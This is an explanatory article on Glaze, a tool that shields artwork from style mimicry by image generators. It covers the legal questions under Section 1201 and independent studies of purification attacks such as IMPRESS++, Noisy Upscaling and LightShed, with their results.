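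Such a claim would appeal to artists because it might succeed even if training on their work turned out to be lawful. According to *Cheap Reverse Engineering and What It Will Do* (2026), courts have repeatedly held that the ban covers circumvention itself, whether or not any infringement follows, and that the usual copyright defences do not apply. But appeals courts disagree about whether the circumvention must have some connection to infringement, as the law firm Loeb & Loeb notes in *Reddit Inc. v. SerpApi LLC* (2026), its summary of a recent ruling.

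The ban protects only a technological measure that "effectively controls access to a work". Under the statutory test, quoted in Authors Alliance's *Suno, Yout, Perplexity AI and §1201* (2025), the measure must in ordinary operation require "the application of information, or a process or a treatment", with the copyright owner's authority, before anyone can gain access. A password on a music service meets this test. Glaze seems not to, because a Glazed picture opens in any browser, and a mimic can download it and train on it without a key. An artist could reply that the protected work is the original picture, and that reaching it requires purification, which is a process. But the process must be one the owner can authorize, as a streaming service does by issuing passwords, and Glaze has no authorized way of removing its changes.

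Glaze might look more like a copy control, the term the U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 1201 of Title 17* uses for a measure that protects a copyright owner's exclusive rights, for example by preventing unauthorized reproduction. Circumventing a copy control is not itself illegal, although what a person does next may infringe copyright. *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (2024) explains that the law bans only making tools whose main purpose is to defeat such controls.

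If a court saw Glaze this way, a mimic who ran IMPRESS would not violate Section 1201, but the researchers who published its code might have to defend themselves. They could point out that they presented it as a tool for evaluating protections, or deny that Glaze is a copy control at all. The statute, reproduced in Duke Law's *Casebook Chapter Fifteen*, requires a copy control to limit "the exercise of a right of a copyright owner". Anyone can copy a Glazed file perfectly, and copyright protects particular works, not an artist's style.

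Later rulings on AI companies' data collection bear on both halves of the Glaze team's suggestion, and they weaken the idea of Glaze as an opt-out statement. The publisher Ziff Davis had accused OpenAI of circumventing robots.txt, a file in which a website asks automated crawlers to stay away. Judge Sidney Stein dismissed the claim in December 2025, and MLex's *US judge rules for OpenAI* (2025) quotes his comparison of the file to a sign asking visitors to "keep off the grass". According to the passage of the ruling in *Are Robots.txt Instructions Legally Binding?*, on Eric Goldman's blog, a crawler needs no process or treatment to get past such a request, because it can just ignore it. On this reasoning, an artist's objection to training would not be an access control, however explicit it was.

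The Reddit case better supports the idea that Glaze is a technical barrier. Reddit sued SerpApi, which sells a scraping tool, and the AI search company Perplexity for getting around SearchGuard, a system that Google uses to block automated visitors from its search results. The defendants argued that SearchGuard could not control access to content that any person could read. The court disagreed and, according to Loeb & Loeb, compared SearchGuard to a face-recognition lock that opens a home to residents but not to other visitors. Glaze is also meant to treat people and machines differently, so an artist's claim might not fail just because anyone can look at a Glazed picture.

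The same ruling poses a difficulty for artists because Glaze works differently from SearchGuard. The court dismissed Reddit's claim under the copy-control part of Section 1201 because SearchGuard blocks access to content but does not govern its later use. Glaze does not block access and interferes only with later use. The ruling was also preliminary. The court found Reddit's allegations plausible enough for the case to continue, but Reddit still has to prove them.

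Courts have disagreed about whether measures that let people view a work but make it hard to copy are access controls. Chambers' *DMCA Section 1201 Claims* cites a 2017 decision in California, *Hattler v. Ashton*, that they are not. Record companies later accused Suno, which makes an AI music generator, of breaking the "rolling cipher" that YouTube uses against downloading. Suno objected that the cipher restricts copying, not access, but a federal judge allowed the companies to add the claim in August 2026, as ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Judge Saylor Grants 1st Motion to Amend Complaint in UMG v Suno* (2026) reports.

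A broad reading of "access" would help artists, but neither the Suno case nor the Reddit case concerns an altered image. In both, the plaintiffs allege that a company had to get past a barrier to obtain the material. A mimic who runs IMPRESS, by contrast, has already downloaded the artwork.

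## What independent tests found later

In June 2024, Robert Hönig, Javier Rando, Nicholas Carlini and Florian Tramèr, of ETH Zurich and Google DeepMind, published the comparison by human judges that both earlier teams had left out. None of them had taken part in the dispute over IMPRESS, although Carlini and Tramèr had co-written the 2021 paper on the failure of Fawkes. Hönig and colleagues designed their study to meet the Glaze team's objections, including contemporary as well as historical artists and using human judges instead of CLIP. The paper appeared at ICLR, a machine-learning conference, in 2025.

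### How the study worked

The researchers chose five contemporary artists from the portfolio site ArtStation and five historical artists from WikiArt. They checked that Stable Diffusion 2.1 could not imitate the contemporary artists when given only their names. Unlike Cao and colleagues, they used the real program, Glaze 1.1.1, at its strongest setting. They fine-tuned the model on 18 works per artist and had it draw ten subjects, including a golden apple and a village in a thunderstorm.

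Each judge compared two pictures of the same subject, with examples of the artist's genuine work alongside. One picture came from a model trained on Glazed works, with or without purification, and the other from a model trained on the unprotected originals. Judges said which picture had the higher quality and, as a separate question, which better matched the artist's style. Five people judged each pair, so the success rate for one artist and one question was:

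$$\text{success rate} = \frac{\text{votes for the picture based on Glazed works}}{10 \text{ subjects} \times 5 \text{ judges}}$$

A rate of 50% means that judges could not tell the two apart, so Glaze had no effect, while a rate near 0% means that it worked.

This comparison separates the effect of Glaze from flaws in the generator's output, which the Glaze team's 2023 ratings had mixed. But a rate of 50% can also mean that both pictures were equally bad. In a separate survey, judges rated imitations based on unprotected art as successful in just over 70% of cases, so some comparisons were between two poor imitations.

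The judges were paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk. Hönig and colleagues would have preferred artists, but most they approached were reluctant to join a study that might expose the limits of protective tools. In a pilot, the workers' answers were barely better than guesses. The researchers then added a training session and rejected anyone who got more than a fifth of the control questions wrong. They argued that lay opinion matters because most art buyers are not artists. That is a fair point about lost sales, but lay judges may miss differences in style that an artist would notice.

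### IMPRESS++ and Noisy Upscaling

Hönig and colleagues scored an extended version of IMPRESS, which they called IMPRESS++, rather than IMPRESS itself. IMPRESS++ still searches for a picture that changes little when encoded and decoded, but it limits how much each pixel can change instead of using LPIPS. It also adds two steps after fine-tuning. Negative prompting steers the model away from the style it learns from protected works, and a diffusion model then cleans up the finished picture.

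IMPRESS treats only the training images, so the scores for IMPRESS++, which adds further steps, don't measure how well IMPRESS works on its own. The paper does show sample pictures made with IMPRESS, and each added step visibly improved them.

Noisy Upscaling, a simpler method, adds random noise to a protected image and then passes it through an upscaler, a model that enlarges pictures and fills in detail. Because the upscaler was trained on noisy images, it removes the noise and most of the perturbation with it. Both steps are needed, since noise alone only covers the perturbation and upscaling alone preserves it. The Glaze team had claimed that its tool resisted a similar method, JPEG compression followed by upscaling. According to Hönig and colleagues, that method fails because the upscaler magnifies the flaws left by compression.

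They also tested random noise alone and DiffPure, an existing method in which a diffusion model adds noise to an image and then removes it.

### Results against Glaze

| Treatment of the Glazed works | Quality | Style |
|---|---|---|
| None (naive mimicry) | 22.2% | 30.8% |
| Random noise | 29.6% | 35.4% |
| IMPRESS++ | 35.4% | 27.8% |
| DiffPure | 32.0% | 37.6% |
| Noisy Upscaling | 39.4% | 41.6% |

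Glaze did worse than its 2023 evaluation implied, even when no one tried to remove it. Hönig and colleagues calculated from the artists' ratings in that evaluation that imitations based on Glazed art should win at most 10% of comparisons. Naive mimicry, which makes no attempt to remove Glaze, won two to three times that share.

IMPRESS++ raised quality by 13 points but scored three points below naive mimicry on style. Even random noise did better on style. The two added steps, cleaning up the finished picture and negative prompting, might explain the low style score. Cleanup removes blemishes but can also smooth away an artist's manner. Negative prompting can push a model too far from the unwanted style, as Hönig and colleagues warn, and the result may not match the artist's style.

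Noisy Upscaling did best on both questions, but its success rate was just under 50%, so Glaze still had some effect on average. A mimic can also try all four treatments and keep the best picture. When the judges' votes were used to choose the best treatment for each picture, the success rate was 56.6% for quality and 51.2% for style. This comparison favors the mimic, who gets four attempts at each picture, while mimicry from unprotected art gets one.

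### Contemporary and historical artists

The Glaze team had argued that IMPRESS has little effect for artists whose work the generator has not already learned. The study's results for individual artists can be used to check this claim. For the contemporary artist labelled A5, IMPRESS++ scored 34% on quality and 18% on style, an average of 26%. The table shows this average for each artist, calculated from the paper's figures for Glaze.

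| Artist | Naive mimicry | IMPRESS++ | Noisy Upscaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 8% | 15% | 21% |
| A2 | 24% | 33% | 44% |
| A3 | 18% | 17% | 33% |
| A4 | 39% | 26% | 56% |
| A5 | 15% | 26% | 36% |
| **Contemporary average** | **21%** | **23%** | **38%** |
| Albrecht Dürer | 12% | 33% | 32% |
| Alphonse Mucha | 44% | 47% | 54% |
| Anna Ostroumova-Lebedeva | 34% | 47% | 39% |
| Edvard Munch | 39% | 39% | 43% |
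| Edward Hopper | 32% | 33% | 47% |
| **Historical average** | **32%** | **40%** | **43%** |

With IMPRESS++, the highest score for a contemporary artist equals the lowest for a historical one. Part of this gap existed before purification, because Glaze protected the contemporary artists better. But IMPRESS++ also closed only 9% of the distance to 50% for contemporary artists, compared with about 43% for historical ones. On style alone, it made the contemporary imitations worse, lowering their average score from 27% to 20%.

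This fits the Glaze team's objection well. Hönig and colleagues concluded that "the main idea of IMPRESS is sound", but their results for Glaze support that conclusion mainly for historical artists and for picture quality.

The objection is not enough to defend Glaze, however, because Noisy Upscaling recovered about 60% of the distance for both contemporary and historical artists. The two groups look even closer in the paper's comparison of success rates, 43.5% for contemporary artists and 42.2% for historical ones, but those figures also include two other protective tools, Mist and Anti-DreamBooth. With Glaze alone, contemporary artists remained slightly better protected.

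Each group has only five artists, so one unusual artist can shift an average considerably. A1 was hard to imitate even from unprotected art, which lowers all three contemporary averages. Each artist's score on a question comes from only 50 votes, so a ten-point difference between two artists may be due to chance.

This study and the IMPRESS paper both tested imitations of Dürer, with very different results. In the IMPRESS experiment, CLIP placed 78% of the imitations based on Glazed works in his genre, suggesting that Glaze had barely worked. Hönig's judges preferred the quality of such imitations in only 2% of comparisons and their style in 22%. The released program may have protected his work better than the re-implementation did. CLIP may also have recognized the genre even in pictures that people found plainly bad, a weakness the Glaze team had complained about.

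### The Glaze team's fine-tuning script

Early in their work, Hönig and colleagues noticed that Glaze protected pictures less well than its 2023 paper had reported. They asked the Glaze team for its fine-tuning script and found that it used DreamBooth with Stable Diffusion 1.5, although the paper described version 2.1. They then compared the team's script with a standard public script for Stable Diffusion 2.1, using the work of Stas Voloshin, a contemporary artist with a cartoon style. Glaze protected his work well against the team's script but much less well against the public one.

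The Glaze team's script also produced substantially worse imitations of one artist's unprotected art, so some of the failure that the team had credited to Glaze may have come from a weak copying method. The evidence is a set of sample pictures for that one artist. Still, a mimic can choose any script, so a protection that depends on the choice is fragile.

The finding also affects how to read the Glaze team's response to IMPRESS, because the response used the same combination. Weak fine-tuning alone cannot explain why imitations based on purified works looked worse than those based on originals, since it would have harmed both equally. But if Glaze disrupts this set-up more than others, any perturbation left after purification would also do more damage there. A mimic with a better script might have produced cleaner imitations of Karla Ortiz's style than the response shows.

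### The Glaze team's answer and version 2.1

Glaze 2.0 came out after the user study had ended. According to its release notes, it offered better protection, especially for smooth art such as anime and cartoons, so Hönig and colleagues tested it on Voloshin's work. The new version left more visible marks on the pictures, but Noisy Upscaling still gave almost perfect imitations. The researchers did not repeat the user study.

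The Glaze Project replied in a note on its website, thanking the researchers for warning it in advance and confirming that Noisy Upscaling had a "significant impact" on version 1 and "some impact" on version 2.0. It objected mainly that the method replaces much of the original picture with content the upscaler generates and so loses detail, especially in faces, textured art and high-contrast work.

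The team first tested its own version of the attack, and later acknowledged in an update to the note that the researchers' code produces better images. Hönig and colleagues had also checked for damage by running Noisy Upscaling on unprotected art. Judges preferred the processed works 50% of the time for quality and 48.3% of the time for style. This suggests that a mimic would lose little by using the attack, but the check covered only two works by each of six artists, and lay judges might not notice lost brushwork.

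Later tests by other researchers partly support the texture objection. *Can Protective Perturbation Safeguard Personal Data from Being Exploited by Stable Diffusion?* (2023) proposed the purifier GrIDPure and tested it on Glaze, among other tools. GrIDPure worked better on photographs and modern-style art than on oil paintings, because purification can remove paint texture along with the perturbation. *BridgePure* (2024) found that both GrIDPure and Noisy Upscaling left visible patterns on Glazed paintings. The paper's own method removed them, but it has to be trained on pairs of protected and unprotected images.

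The Glaze team now considers smooth, flat-coloured art the most vulnerable to Noisy Upscaling, although its response to IMPRESS described smooth surfaces as the hardest for purification to restore. These claims can both be true because the two methods work differently. IMPRESS adjusts the existing picture and can leave stray marks in an area such as a clear sky, while an upscaler redraws the sky, which has little detail to get wrong.

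The team released Glaze 2.1 alongside its note, adding what it called "short term tweaks" against Noisy Upscaling. The team published sample pictures but no ratings, and said results vary considerably between styles and artists. *GLEAN* (2024) later trained a removal model on version 2.1 and reported promising results.

The two teams also disagree about whether an imperfect tool is worth releasing. The Glaze team compares its program to virus scanners and spam filters, which are useful even though attackers sometimes get past them. It also says artists know they will have to update the program. The comparison is imperfect because an updated virus scanner protects the same computer from then on, whereas an updated Glaze cannot change pictures a mimic has already downloaded.

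Hönig and colleagues worry that a false sense of security leads artists to post work they would otherwise have kept offline. Neither team measured whether this happens. If most artists would have posted the work anyway, even weak protection helps them, though it visibly changes their pictures.

### LightShed and ordinary image models

Newer removal methods need less knowledge of how a particular protection works. *LightShed* (Foerster, Behrouzi and colleagues, USENIX Security 2025) uses the fact that anyone can run the protective tools. A researcher can protect a large set of pictures, train a network on the results to recognize the perturbation, and then subtract it from other people's images.

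Foerster and colleagues name Glaze among the tools they defeated, but the figure most often cited for LightShed is for Nightshade, another program from the Glaze team, which corrupts what a model learns about a subject instead of a style. LightShed correctly flagged 99.98% of images protected by Nightshade. That figure measures detection and does not measure how well a mimic could imitate an artist from the cleaned pictures. The paper's abstract does not specify which version of Glaze they tested.

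LightShed works because the perturbations that Glaze and Nightshade add have a regular structure. In *Interpreting Structured Perturbations in Image Protection Methods for Diffusion Models*, Martin, Chan and Ma (2025) examined how LightShed processes images protected by each tool and found both kinds consistently detectable. Applying the two tools in sequence made the perturbations easier to detect. The detector the Glaze team tried in 2023 was far less reliable.

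Pleimling, Abdullah and colleagues (2026), in *Off-The-Shelf Image-to-Image Models Are All You Need…*, used ordinary image-to-image models, including the open model FLUX and OpenAI's GPT-4o, instead of a specialized method. They gave the models protected pictures and a short written instruction to remove noise. This weakened or defeated six kinds of protection, including watermarks and defences against deepfakes. The six did not include Glaze, and the tests of style mimicry used Mist, which also targets the encoder.

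In one of those tests, researchers fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 with DreamBooth on 19 Van Gogh paintings protected by Mist. Cleaning the paintings with FLUX raised the share of imitations for which CLIP ranked Van Gogh's style among its top three labels from 1.3% to 74.6%, but CLIP ranked his style first for only 4.1%. The Glaze team's objections to the IMPRESS experiment also apply here, because Van Gogh's style is among those that image generators have learned best and the measure is a CLIP score.

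Pleimling and colleagues also ran a user study, but it used pictures of cats and asked about realism and image quality instead of an artist's style. Participants strongly preferred results cleaned by GPT-4o to those from Noisy Upscaling or LightShed, and LightShed failed to remove Mist effectively. But participants did not reliably rate pictures based on untreated Mist images as lower in quality than clean ones. With 15 participants in one part and six in the other, the study is better evidence of which cleaning method gives attractive pictures than of whether protection had failed.

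The researchers then tried to harden two other protections by including their own attack when they calculated the perturbation, much as Cao and colleagues had tried with Glaze. In one test, only 17% of the images survived the attack. These results make it likely that Glaze is vulnerable to the same models, particularly as image-to-image models improve, but they do not measure Glaze's vulnerability.

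*How Well Is My Artwork Protected?*, published in November 2026, tested Noisy Upscaling against newer protections on 100 artworks and found that it removes most of their effect. Unlike Glaze, those protections limit the change to each pixel, so the result is only indirect evidence about Glaze. The paper's system, PATINA, predicts which protection suits a given picture and warns the artist when none is likely to work. Hönig and colleagues had criticized existing tools for giving artists no way to check this.

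Later papers have said little about how well the original IMPRESS removes Glaze. *BlurGuard* shows the effect of IMPRESS on pictures protected by PhotoGuard rather than Glaze. Martin and colleagues call the real-world impact of IMPRESS contested, but they cite the Glaze team for this, not a new experiment. No one appears to have published scores from human judges for the original method against any version of Glaze.
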